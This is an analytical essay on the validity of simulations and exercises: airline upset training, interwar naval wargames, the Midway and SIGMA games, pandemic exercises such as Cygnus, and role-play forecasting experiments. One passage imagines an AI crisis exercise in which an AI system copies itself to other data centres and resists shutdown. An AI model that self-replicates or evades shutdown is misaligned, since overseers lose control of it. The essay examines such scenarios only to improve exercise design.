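For upset training, the operator must establish the simulator's validation envelope, the combinations of wing angle and sideslip for which data support the simulation, and keep the training manoeuvres inside it. The instructor's station must show whether the simulation is still inside that envelope, whether the aircraft has exceeded its own operating limits, and what the trainee is doing with the controls. If a manufacturer has too little data on some kinds of stall, it can declare this, and the FAA can then approve the simulator only for the other kinds.

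These limits apply to the simulated aircraft, so a scenario can stay within them and still be false. American maintained that its bank angle exercise never went beyond valid simulator data. If so, an instructor watching the display throughout could have seen no warning while the pilot learned the wrong lesson from disabled controls and an imaginary wake. FAA inspectors had done their annual evaluation of the airline's A300 simulator two months before the crash, but their tests didn't include such extreme positions. In 2016 the FAA considered requiring particular features for triggering upsets, but decided that this was generally outside the scope of a rule on simulators and left scenario design to separate guidance.

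### Exercises with no validated range

A facilitator can disable a player's controls by ruling that an action fails. Suppose the designers of an AI exercise want officials to practise dealing with a system that is copying itself to other data centres. In the first turn, a player orders a shutdown. That would end the exercise early, so the facilitator rules that the shutdown fails. The player may go home believing that early shutdowns don't work, when the facilitator only needed the exercise to continue. American's solution would work here too, and it requires no data about AI. The designers could start the exercise after the shutdown has failed and tell the players that the failure is a premise.

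Players are unlikely to discover such a problem. Five of the six pilots in the 2002 tests noticed at least once that the controls weren't responding. But a trainee who had just heard a warning about a 747's wake could have blamed the wake, and one whose instructor had stressed speed could have thought they were reacting too slowly. The people who objected to the course in 1997 relied on knowledge from outside the simulator. One of American's managers, citing manufacturers' test pilots, called the course's teaching on the rudder "exceptionally dangerous" and warned that the simulators would probably give pilots false confidence. Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly praised the course that summer but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it didn't teach pilots to use the rudder first, and added a warning to its video.

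By the FAA's standard for experts, nobody would qualify to approve a simulated AGI crisis as a whole, because nobody has been through one. Some people would qualify for parts of it. A former minister can judge whether a cabinet would decide as quickly as it does in the exercise, and a data-centre engineer knows how long it takes to cut the power. Experience of other AI exercises alone wouldn't qualify someone, just as stalling only simulators wouldn't qualify a pilot to approve a simulated stall.

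A rough match with reality is also harder to justify in an AI exercise. The FAA could accept one because engineers understand the physics of a stall, and the same recovery works across the range of ways an aircraft might behave. The designer of an AI exercise can vary events between sessions, and a response that succeeds every time is a safer lesson than one that succeeded once. But the designer also chose the range of events, and the real one may fall outside it. Telling players which rulings rest on evidence and which are guesses would still help, but it would not validate that range.

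The comparison with Flight 587 is weakest on how much time people have to act. The first officer had seconds, and he had practised the exercise in four separate sessions. An official who comes away from one AI exercise wrongly believing that shutdowns fail will often have time to ask an engineer before acting.

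## Wargames that were later tested by war

Militaries sometimes fight a war they have already gamed, and historians can then compare the two. People who argue about wargaming often cite a few such cases, including the US Naval War College's games about Japan, the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, and two American games about Vietnam.

Umpires ran these games in different ways. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a paper mainly about AI umpires, sets out the standard terms. In rigid adjudication, umpires apply rules and data fixed in advance. In free adjudication, they use their professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, but the lead umpire may change it.

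### Lead ships on a tiled floor

The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, taught its students mostly through games, and its umpires followed unusually detailed rules. In *The Blue Sword*, Vlahos (1980) found 318 surviving game records from 1919 to 1941. The class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 days on games and related exercises.

A campaign game began on charts. The two teams sat behind screens, wrote orders and drew their ships' movements on tracing paper. Umpires copied both teams' movements onto a master plot and told the teams when their ships made contact. Once the main fleets met, the players moved to the tiled floor of a large hall, where they manoeuvred lead ships less than an inch long. Each move stood for three minutes of battle.

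Gunfire took the most work to score. The umpires looked up the normal effect of a ship's guns at that range, then multiplied it by a series of corrections. If the tables gave 5 hits, and the corrections were 0.8 for damaged guns, 0.7 for being under fire and 0.9 for the sun's glare, the umpires would score 5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5 hits. They measured damage in equivalent hits from 14-inch shells. A battleship could take 15 to 20 of these before it sank, a cruiser three to five, and a destroyer about one. A single move could require 45 calculations and 200 pages of tables. Jon Scott Logel of the college's wargaming department says in the Hoover Institution's discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) that adjudication at its most elaborate took 57 minutes for three minutes of play.

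These rules kept umpires from favouring one side during a game, but the results still depended on the numbers in the tables. American intelligence couldn't find out how thick the deck armour was on foreign ships, or how well foreign shells exploded. The tables also left out lucky hits, so no ship could blow up as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941. Norman Friedman, a naval historian in the same discussion, says that one college president, William Sims, cheated. Sims wanted to show that the Washington naval treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States, so he credited British guns with more power than they had. With the correct figures, the American fleet did better than the British.

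The Navy also held large exercises with real ships, which could check some of the college's assumptions. After a game in 1933, for instance, officers urged the Navy to make refuelling large warships at sea routine, and the Navy authorised trials six years later. Ernest King, who led the Navy during the war, came to want aircraft carriers to operate apart from battleships. Logel traces this view to both a 1933 game and the exercises at sea.

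But the ships in an exercise don't sink, so exercises couldn't test the damage tables. Exercises also tested scouting poorly. A naval officer once told Friedman that a full-scale exercise has to give everyone something to do, because a fleet that fails to find its opponent has wasted a fortune. A game on paper could let a fleet search without success. In a game played the year after the 1933 one, the player commanding the Japanese fleet spent several weeks of game time looking for the Americans in the North Pacific.

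### What Nimitz remembered

Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet from just after Pearl Harbor until the end of the war, gave the games their most famous endorsement. In a lecture that the college's archive lists as *An Address to Naval War College* (1960), he said that officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A longer version makes an exception for the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. According to Logel, the familiar wording took shape in 1962, when the college corresponded with the retired admiral. The remark is therefore a recollection from at least 15 years after the war, which the college helped to phrase.

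The best evidence for Nimitz's view is the main game of 1933. At the time, the Navy planned to send its fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines, and in the game the American side beat the Japanese fleet, as it usually did. But Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who evaluated the games, noticed that most of the surviving American battleships had damage below the waterline. They would need to keep their pumps running, and because there was nowhere in the southern Philippines to repair them, they would eventually sink at anchor. The Japanese ships could return to their dockyards for repairs. Van Auken's report reached the head of the Navy, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific, broadly the way the United States later fought the war.

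By the usual measure, the American players had won that game. Van Auken found the flaw by asking where anyone would repair their ships, a question he could answer without guessing what Japan would do. The game was useful because it led him to a fact he could check outside it. The Navy had already ignored a different kind of warning. Friedman says its codebreakers followed a Japanese exercise and discovered that Japan had a good answer to the American plan, but nobody changed the plan.

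Other parts of the war did surprise people. In the big games, Japan always opened the war by invading the Philippines, but the real war began with an attack on Pearl Harbor that wrecked much of the American battle fleet. Officers spent years preparing for one decisive clash between lines of battleships, which Vlahos says never came. Friedman adds that the Americans didn't know about Japan's torpedoes, or how bad its navy was at saving damaged ships.

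Night fighting shows how hard it can be to judge whether a wargame predicted something. A set of Hoover Institution discussion questions lists Japan's skill at night fighting among the things the games largely missed. Yet in a 1933 game that Vlahos describes, the Japanese side made two massive torpedo attacks at night, and only seven American battleships came through the crossing undamaged. The players expected the tactic, but they couldn't learn from each other how good real Japanese crews were, because Americans played the Japanese side and, in Friedman's view, played it as Americans.

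### Two rulings before Midway

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy played a wargame of its plan to capture Midway, a Pacific atoll, and destroy the American carriers that came to defend it. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the chief umpire, served under Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who was responsible for the plan. A month later, Japan lost four carriers in the real battle. In the popular story, the game had predicted the disaster and Ugaki overruled the result.

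*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a study by a US Air Force officer, distinguishes two rulings. The first came after the player commanding the American carriers arrived earlier than expected and attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank. An umpire ruled the move impossible, moved the American carriers elsewhere and replayed the turn. In the real battle, the Americans attacked at essentially the same time and place as the player had.

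The second ruling concerned bombers based on Midway. An umpire rolled dice and credited them with nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so *Akagi* survived. *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a later game about the next stage of the campaign.

Ugaki had a defensible reason for the change. As the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) points out, real B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and hit nothing. High-altitude bombers were bad at hitting moving ships, so Ugaki's three hits were more realistic than the nine from the dice. The ruling against the flank attack seems much harder to defend, because dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage.

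Ugaki may not have changed the result. No records of the game survive, and the story comes from a 1951 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a senior naval pilot who attended, and Masatake Okumiya. The museum's curator treats Fuchida as the only witness. Hanson identifies Okumiya as the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, which would mean both men were there, but their book doesn't provide two independent accounts. They were also writing for Japanese readers who were angry with their wartime leaders.

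Fuchida was wrong about other things. He claimed Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive-bombers arrived, but official records indicate they were still in their hangars. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or “A Tale of Three Whoppers”*, attacked his reliability. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called that work unsound and objected to its stated aim to "bury Fuchida". Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett. A key point in their dispute was whether Fuchida had demanded another strike at Pearl Harbor, and resolving it wouldn't establish what Ugaki did in the game. For the flank attack, Hanson also draws on a separate account by another Japanese author, Masataka Chihaya.

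Yamamoto seems to have seen the danger that an American fleet might appear while his carriers' aircraft were away attacking Midway. At the end of the game, he asked what the carriers would do in that case, and a staff officer answered with a slogan that meant roughly "we'll wipe them out". Yamamoto told the carrier commander, Chuichi Nagumo, to keep half of certain bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. According to Hanson, Nagumo's force didn't follow the order. Nagumo had always disliked the plan, but Yamamoto had earlier criticised him for a lack of aggression, and Nagumo kept his doubts to himself during the game.

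The same navy had responded better to a bad result in September 1941, when it gamed an attack on Pearl Harbor. In that game, American patrols found the Japanese force and the defenders sank two carriers. Kanji Ogawa, the officer leading the American side, had watched defence exercises at Pearl Harbor in the 1930s. Japanese planners then changed the route so that the carriers came from the north and made the last stretch at high speed in the dark. Yamamoto badly wanted both operations, but at this stage his planners were still willing to change the details in response to a game.

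### The SIGMA games

In 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games about Vietnam, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September, to explore whether gradually increasing military pressure, especially bombing, could make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. American officials and officers played both sides, and a control team decided what their moves achieved. The team relied largely on free adjudication because there was no table for how much bombing a government would endure. The September players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

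By most accounts, bombing failed to make the North give way in either game. The communist side answered each increase in pressure by stepping up the war in the South, and the American side had to choose between sending many more troops and backing down. In the actual war, the United States began sustained bombing in March 1965 and sent its first combat units the same month. By the end of 1968 it had more than half a million troops in Vietnam, and North Vietnam was still fighting.

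There were probably several reasons why policy didn't follow the games. The Johnson administration was already committed to preventing a communist victory in the South, and a warning about bombing didn't give it another way to do that. The result could also support opposite policies. LeMay wanted heavier bombing from the start, so he could blame the gradual approach. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed escalation, could treat the result as a reason to stay out. Anyone who disliked both conclusions could dismiss the result as the control team's opinion.

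That last objection was reasonable in 1964. The later war makes the control team's judgement look good, but officials had to decide without knowing what would happen. To trust the result, they needed to know why the control team thought North Vietnam would hold out, and whether people who knew the country well agreed.

### The umpire as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher, argued in 2013 that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame, in Epstein's summary, because they decide what everyone else has to accept as real. Downes-Martin said game designers wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. He wants analysts to study adjudicators' behaviour as closely as players'. He also thinks the reasoning behind players' decisions is more valuable than the decisions themselves.

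*Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from the US research organisation CNA, describes a fault called the hand wave, in which umpires lose track of their assumptions and allow something that breaks the game's own rules. If an umpire rules on Monday that a port is out of action and on Tuesday lets a fleet refuel there, the players may learn something false about supply. The paper suggests that umpires write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Without the umpires' notes, nobody can tell whether the later game was meant to start afresh, which might have made *Kaga*'s reappearance after it had sunk harmless.

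Hanson accepts umpires reversing a result when they need to correct a gross error or let people finish their training, as long as they record what happened and why. Other safeguards include rotating the umpires, or asking several of them to estimate the odds before seeing each other's answers. These make it harder for one person's bias to decide a game, but umpires who share a false belief will still produce a false result.

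The US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 shows how reversing a wargame's result can go wrong. Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on it, partly to test a new concept for winning wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side and sank most of the American fleet on the first day. The umpires put the ships back in play and restarted the game so the remaining training could go ahead.

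Hanson finds the restart easier to defend than what followed. The umpires stopped Van Riper's forces from resisting an amphibious landing and gave orders directly to his chief of staff. Van Riper eventually stepped down, saying that the organisers had turned a free contest into a scripted one. They said that he had exceeded his role. His American opponent in the game, General B. B. Bell, defended his methods. The first-day sinking was also an umpires' result, and no war has tested it, although people often retell the episode as proof that the fleet was vulnerable. The organisers could have refloated the ships for training and still treated the sinking as a reason to investigate the fleet's defences.

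### Counting the misses

All these stories have survived partly because of what happened afterwards. If Japan had won at Midway, few people would care how an umpire had ruled on *Akagi*. If bombing had brought North Vietnam to terms, LeMay's admirers might now cite SIGMA as an example of how games mislead. A handful of remembered successes therefore can't show how often wargames are right. For that, one needs a hit rate:

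Hit rate = correct predictions / all predictions made

Five striking successes would be much more impressive out of six predictions than out of 300. We also need to know how often people who hadn't played would have been right. By the 1930s many American officers already expected a war with Japan, so beginning a game with one showed little foresight.

The share of Newport games played against Japan depends on which games are counted. Of the 136 surviving strategic games, 127 were against Japan. Of the 106 purely tactical games, 52 were against Britain, which became an ally, and only 49 against Japan. The college chose the Royal Navy largely because it was the toughest opponent available, so it would be unfair to call the British games failed predictions. But if they weren't predictions, the games against Japan weren't necessarily predictions either.

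Playing a war many times also produces coincidences. Vlahos points to a 1929 game that called for an October landing in the Philippines, where American troops did land in October 1944. The match is less remarkable than it sounds. If the month were chosen at random in 100 games, about eight would have an October landing. The location also differed, since the troops in the game landed south of Manila and the real ones landed on Leyte, a different island. Nimitz said that students had fought the war "in so many different ways", which makes it likely that something in the games would match the real war. If organisers run enough AI exercises, something in them is likely to match later events too.

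Even a single game can be hard to score. In the revised Pearl Harbor game, the attack succeeded, as it did in reality. But the Japanese players sank or badly damaged three American carriers and lost one of their own. In the real attack, the American carriers weren't in port and Japan lost no carriers. Unless someone had said beforehand which results would count, a critic and an admirer could both cite the game as support.

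Remembered successes can make people trust wargames too much. According to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, Japanese naval leaders credited insights from wargames for their victory over Russia in 1904–05. Between the world wars, their officers increasingly used game results as evidence. A fairer record would include every game, with predictions written down in advance. Researchers have come closer to this in controlled tests of role-play.

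### Training officers instead

Many defenders of the Newport games would say the games shouldn't be judged by their hit rate, because the college was trying to train officers. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the story behind Nimitz's remark a myth and argues that the games mattered because of how they shaped officers. Nimitz made a similar point days before Pearl Harbor, when he told the college's students that their education would let them think about a problem in similar ways, act independently and still carry out a common plan.

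Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the American victory. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, he stresses that the games included many aircraft, so officers who weren't pilots learned what aircraft could do. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist, commanded carriers successfully at Midway. William Halsey arrived at the college as a destroyer officer and left wanting aviation training. British naval students, by contrast, heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and Friedman considers the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air mostly undistinguished.

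This is a better argument than the one from prediction, but it needs evidence too. The two navies differed in far more than their teaching. Japan's navy also gamed a great deal, and the historian Thomas Allen remarked that the losers of the Second World War took gaming more seriously than the winners. Hanson replies that this is only a correlation and that the losers often ignored what their games showed. That is fair, but the link between America's gaming and its victory is also only a correlation.

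The list of famous graduates is also weak evidence that the games worked. Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet when Japan surprised it at Pearl Harbor, had studied at Newport too. Neither his career nor Nimitz's shows whether the games helped. The Navy was sending promising officers to the college in those years, and its war planning division accepted only graduates. Many of them might have risen without the games, and nobody has a comparable group of admirals who skipped the games to test this.

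Some of the training probably worked. Students practised writing clear orders, working out how far a fleet could go on its fuel, and considering what an opponent could do before choosing their own move. The umpires could give sound feedback on much of this because they knew the distances and how fast American ships burned fuel, but they knew much less about how Japanese commanders would behave. The students also had most of a year to practise, whereas someone who joins an AI exercise for an afternoon may make only a few decisions and never get to try again.

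## Pandemic exercises and the arrival of COVID-19

The British and American governments wrote detailed reports on two large influenza pandemic exercises before COVID-19 had spread widely in either country, whereas no records survive of the Japanese game before Midway. Two smaller pandemic exercises, in New York and South Korea, used an invented coronavirus.

The British exercise, Cygnus, took place over three days in October 2016. According to Public Health England's official report, *Annex B* (2020), more than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons. Most worked from their usual offices and communicated by phone and email, while eight people playing journalists rang them for comment. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The exercise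 centred on four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

The American series, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and ended with a four-day exercise. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists carry a new flu home from China. Players from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals picked up the scenario 47 days after its first American case. The scenario's forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

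Event 201 was much smaller and took place on a single day, 18 October 2019. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted it in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, according to the centre's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health played a fictional advisory board. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* lists the problems they discussed: medical supplies and treatments, trade and travel, the economy, and communication with the public. ContagionLive's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* reports that the scenario began with 500,000 cases and ended with more than 10 million.

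### Gaps that were really there

Public Health England concluded after Cygnus that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the mild flu pandemic of 2009. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could look after them. Players also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment without any evidence of how the public would react.

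The main findings held up. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity before the virus arrived. Officials had repeatedly identified social care as a weakness, and it was still one in 2020.

In the American exercise, HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them. It estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or drugs for itself, and other countries would be trying to buy the same imports. States didn't know how to request supplies from the federal government. In the spring of 2020, American hospitals did run short of masks, and states bid against each other for them.

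These findings depended very little on how the virus behaved. Officials could confirm them by reading a law or counting factories, much as Van Auken could check where there were dockyards for damaged battleships. The gaps they revealed would also matter in other emergencies, including the AI-made virus in a later RAND exercise.

Players in the American exercise were unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief, covered a pandemic, and HHS reported that the disaster fund was probably unavailable. However, in March 2020 the president invoked the Act, which gave the response access to the fund. The exercise revealed officials' confusion about the law, but it couldn't show how a president would settle the question under pressure.

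Event 201 looked the most prophetic because its virus was a coronavirus. So many people asked about this that the organisers issued a statement denying it was a prediction (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). The scenario's 65 million deaths were a poor match for the just over 7 million that Hallett cites as reported worldwide by March 2024, although the true number is probably far higher. The resemblance did little to make the exercise a useful test, because the advisory board didn't exist outside the game and its members had no plan of their own to try out or agency to improve afterwards.

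### Repairs that stalled

In October 2020, ministers told Parliament that they had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations from Cygnus (Parallel Parliament, 2020). But a progress table from June 2020, which Hallett obtained, listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete. These accounts can both be true, since a department can act on a recommendation without finishing the work.

The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to fix the problems, with an original deadline of early 2018. The board produced a draft emergency law, which ministers said they were able to adapt quickly in 2020, and did some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. Plans for expanding health and social care were still unfinished when the pandemic began. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *PPP* (2023) shows that about two years after Cygnus, officials asked the board to postpone a planned tabletop exercise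 and schedule a national one for 2022. The board then didn't meet for a year from November 2018.

Officials largely blamed the delay in the pandemic work on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took many of the staff. Two former ministers argued that Yellowhammer also helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of supply chains. Hallett accepts that there were some benefits but points out that the pandemic work was already late and would have missed its deadline anyway.

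Hallett also blames a bureaucracy that treated writing a report as the end of the job. After the SARS outbreak in 2003, an exercise called Shipshape identified problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Most of these problems came up again in exercises over the next 13 years. Few outsiders could press for fixes, because the government didn't publish the Cygnus report until 2020. Hallett now wants a public report within three months of every exercise and, within six months, a plan setting out who will do what.

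The American government had less time to act on Crimson Contagion. The head of preparedness at HHS dated his covering letter on the exercise 9 December 2019, six weeks before the first confirmed case in the United States. HuffPost, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Six weeks was too short to build mask factories, but some of the problems had already appeared in earlier exercises, where players were also confused about the Stafford Act.

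*Biodefense* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counted 74 exercises on biological threats that several agencies held jointly between 2009 and 2019. The agencies didn't routinely compare the results to look for recurring problems, so they might mistake a long-standing weakness for a new one.

### The wrong disease

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 national strategy dealt only with flu and, in her view, gave too little thought to preventing the disease from spreading. Cygnus followed the same approach, and because it started in week seven, it skipped the period when the government might have tried to stop the outbreak.

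Players in the flu exercises also had tools that nobody had against COVID-19. In Cygnus, the government had already released its stockpile of antiviral drugs. In Crimson Contagion, antivirals worked against the virus, and officials could use a stockpiled vaccine as a first dose even though it didn't match the new strain. In early 2020, governments had no proven drug or vaccine, so they had to rely on testing, isolation and keeping people apart. Before then, no exercise in the UK had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

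It was reasonable to worry about flu, which was at the top of the government's risk register, but there were also warnings about other diseases. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) as urgent research priorities, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" to stand for an unknown disease.

In February 2016, the UK rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which began with three patients with MERS and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The players asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody finished the briefing paper or the work on quarantine.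 In September 2020, the department conceded that a better understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

Alice involved a coronavirus and Cygnus a national emergency, so together they contained much of what officials needed to imagine COVID-19. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England connected the two and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Ministers came closer in February 2017, when a committee discussing Cygnus agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, but the readiness board left this out of its work plan.

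Official strategy had already focused on flu for five years before Cygnus. The exercise's designers built that strategy's main assumption into the scenario, so the players couldn't test it. There is little evidence that taking part made anyone's decisions worse in 2020, so Cygnus isn't a clear case of negative transfer. The American evaluators had a related problem, because they looked for gaps by comparing players' decisions with existing plans. That method can show where a flu plan is unclear or where people don't follow it, but it can't show that the next disease won't be flu.

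### What South Korea owed to its exercise

On 17 December 2019, two weeks before China announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, 22 South Korean officials and scientists rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown disease. *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) describes the scenario, in which a family falls ill after a tour of China, two of them die, and the infection spreads to a nurse and the father's friends and colleagues. The players had to find the cause by ruling out known diseases, growing the virus and reading its genetic sequence, which took until 29 December in the story. The discussion highlighted the value of a pan-coronavirus test, which detects coronaviruses in general, including ones nobody has seen before.

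The laboratory team had such a test ready in early January. On 19 January it tested a traveller from Wuhan who had been stopped at Incheon airport with a fever. The result was positive, sequencing confirmed the new virus, and South Korea recorded its first official case the next day.

The Japan Times (2020) reported that the exercise "led directly" to the tools that South Korea used. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who ran it, told the Taipei Times (2020) that the scenario's match with the real outbreak was "blind luck", but he also said his colleagues had been worried about a new coronavirus. The scenario therefore seems to have been a sensible choice that became relevant unusually soon.

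The exercise deserves less credit for the tools. Both newspapers dated the procedure for identifying the virus to the exercise, but Kim, Kang and colleagues make clear in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that the agency's scientists had drawn it up in 2018. They write that the agency added the pan-coronavirus test because of the recent exercise and early reports that a coronavirus might be causing the Wuhan disease. Those reports alone might have been enough. China released the virus's genome on 12 January, and the next day the World Health Organization shared a test specific to the virus, which the Koreans adapted and sent to laboratories around the country. Without the exercise, they would probably have found their first case a little later, perhaps by days.

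South Korea's famously large-scale testing owed much more to MERS. In 2015 the country had 186 confirmed cases, and demand for tests exceeded its laboratories' capacity. There were no approved kits, so hospitals had to use products intended only for research. Afterwards the government created a fast-track approval system and a standing group to work with private laboratories. When it first used the system, for the Zika virus in 2016, bringing in private laboratories took about 60 days, compared with 10 days in 2020. By 9 March, 118 institutions could together run about 20,000 tests a day.

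The Koreans had therefore tried out their testing system on a real disease before they needed it for COVID-19, and they learned from Zika how long each step took. They couldn't have learned this from the tabletop exercise, because its players only discussed the laboratory work. Its scenario also ended with no new patients for four weeks. The British players in Exercise Alice had looked at the same MERS outbreak and asked for some of the same measures. By 2020, South Korea had the laboratories, contracts and approval rules to carry them out, but the UK didn't.

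### What the players learned

Most of this evidence concerns organisations. It is much harder to tell whether any of the players became better at handling a pandemic, partly because organisers tend to ask people what they thought of the exercise. After Cygnus, 93% of those who returned a feedback form agreed that the exercise had raised important issues and lessons, and nobody disagreed. But someone can see that an exercise has raised an important issue without knowing what to do about it.

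A before-and-after questionnaire comes a little closer to measuring what an exercise teaches. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* describes an October 2022 exercise in Toronto in which staff of care homes and similar places rated their own knowledge and preparedness on a five-point scale before and after taking part. To find out whether higher ratings reflected real skill, researchers could compare how quickly trained and untrained homes contained their next flu outbreak. That would have been difficult because the organisers designed the exercise for every home they supported, which left no obvious comparison group.

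Flu outbreaks in care homes are common enough for such a study, but national pandemics are rare, and the people who rehearse for one may have left by the time it comes. Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary who chaired a COBR meeting in Cygnus, had left the post by July 2018. His successor, Matt Hancock, was in charge when COVID-19 arrived. Hancock told the inquiry that he had known about Cygnus and the readiness board and found them reassuring, because there seemed to be a structure for dealing with the problems.

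An organisation can keep a lesson after its staff leave by turning it into a stockpile, a law or a contract with a laboratory. It can also check that the problem has been fixed, for instance by counting masks. However, a person learning to judge an unfamiliar crisis needs the repeated feedback that Kahneman and Klein described. Cygnus gave ministers only a few meetings, all set around the same point in the pandemic, so they never saw whether their choices would have saved lives.

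They also got no practice at the hardest judgement of early 2020, working out what kind of crisis they faced. In Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, the organisers told everyone at the start that the disease was flu and how far it had spread. The Korean laboratory staff did have to identify an unknown disease, but they had tests that gave a definite answer. A minister in January 2020 had to decide whether the flu plan still applied while experts disagreed and the data were poor.

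Hallett recommends that future exercises run from the first cases through several waves, and that outside experts challenge their design. Ministers could then practise abandoning a plan that no longer fits, although they would still learn about the disease from whoever wrote the scenario.

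## Experiments that scored exercises against real outcomes

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, compared role-play with other ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. He took conflicts that had already ended, changed the names and asked people who didn't recognise them what happened next. Because he knew how each conflict had ended, he could mark every forecast right or wrong without waiting for new events.

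In 1999 the New Zealand government split its state electricity generator into three, and executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the companies' managers to predict how the new market would behave. They ignored the result because it clashed so badly with their own ideas about the market. One of Contact's managers later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". Like Nimitz's remark about the Newport games, this story is a recollection of a single success.

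### Acting out old conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested three methods on six real conflicts. In one, American football players and team owners disagreed over how to share revenue, and participants had to choose between a long, medium or short strike and no strike. The players actually struck for most of the season. In another, the directors of a steel company had to decide whether to buy one new plant, two or none. Green based this case on a documentary about British Steel, whose board bought two.

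Most of the role-players were students. Each read a description of their role before reading about the conflict, then joined a group with one person for each role. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, there were two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whose help the two sides had to accept if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. The players wore name badges, arranged their own meetings and could improvise as long as they stayed in character. Each group's decision was the result, so there was no umpire. At the end, the group picked the option on Green's list that best matched its decision, and Green counted that as the group's forecast.

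The other participants read about the conflicts without acting them out. Some, again mostly students, relied on their own judgement. The rest were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 took part.

On average across the six conflicts, the role-playing groups chose the right option 64% of the time. The game theorists were right 37% of the time and the people using their own judgement 28%, about the same as picking at random (27%).

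The game theorists led unaided judgement only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product. The game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, against 76% for the role-players. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), J. Scott Armstrong argued for leaving the case out because the company's customers had no role in it, so the players had nobody to bargain with. Without it, the game theorists scored 28%, the same as chance, and the role-players 61%. The exclusion might look suspicious because it removes the only case in which the game theorists had won, but Armstrong had already written that role-play suits conflicts in which the parties interact, so he didn't invent the reason to fit the result.

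Some game theorists replied that other kinds of conflict might suit them better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: a takeover battle between telephone companies, an employee's dispute about her pay grade, and a 1975 confrontation in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. The table combines these with the five earlier conflicts that involved interaction.

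| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
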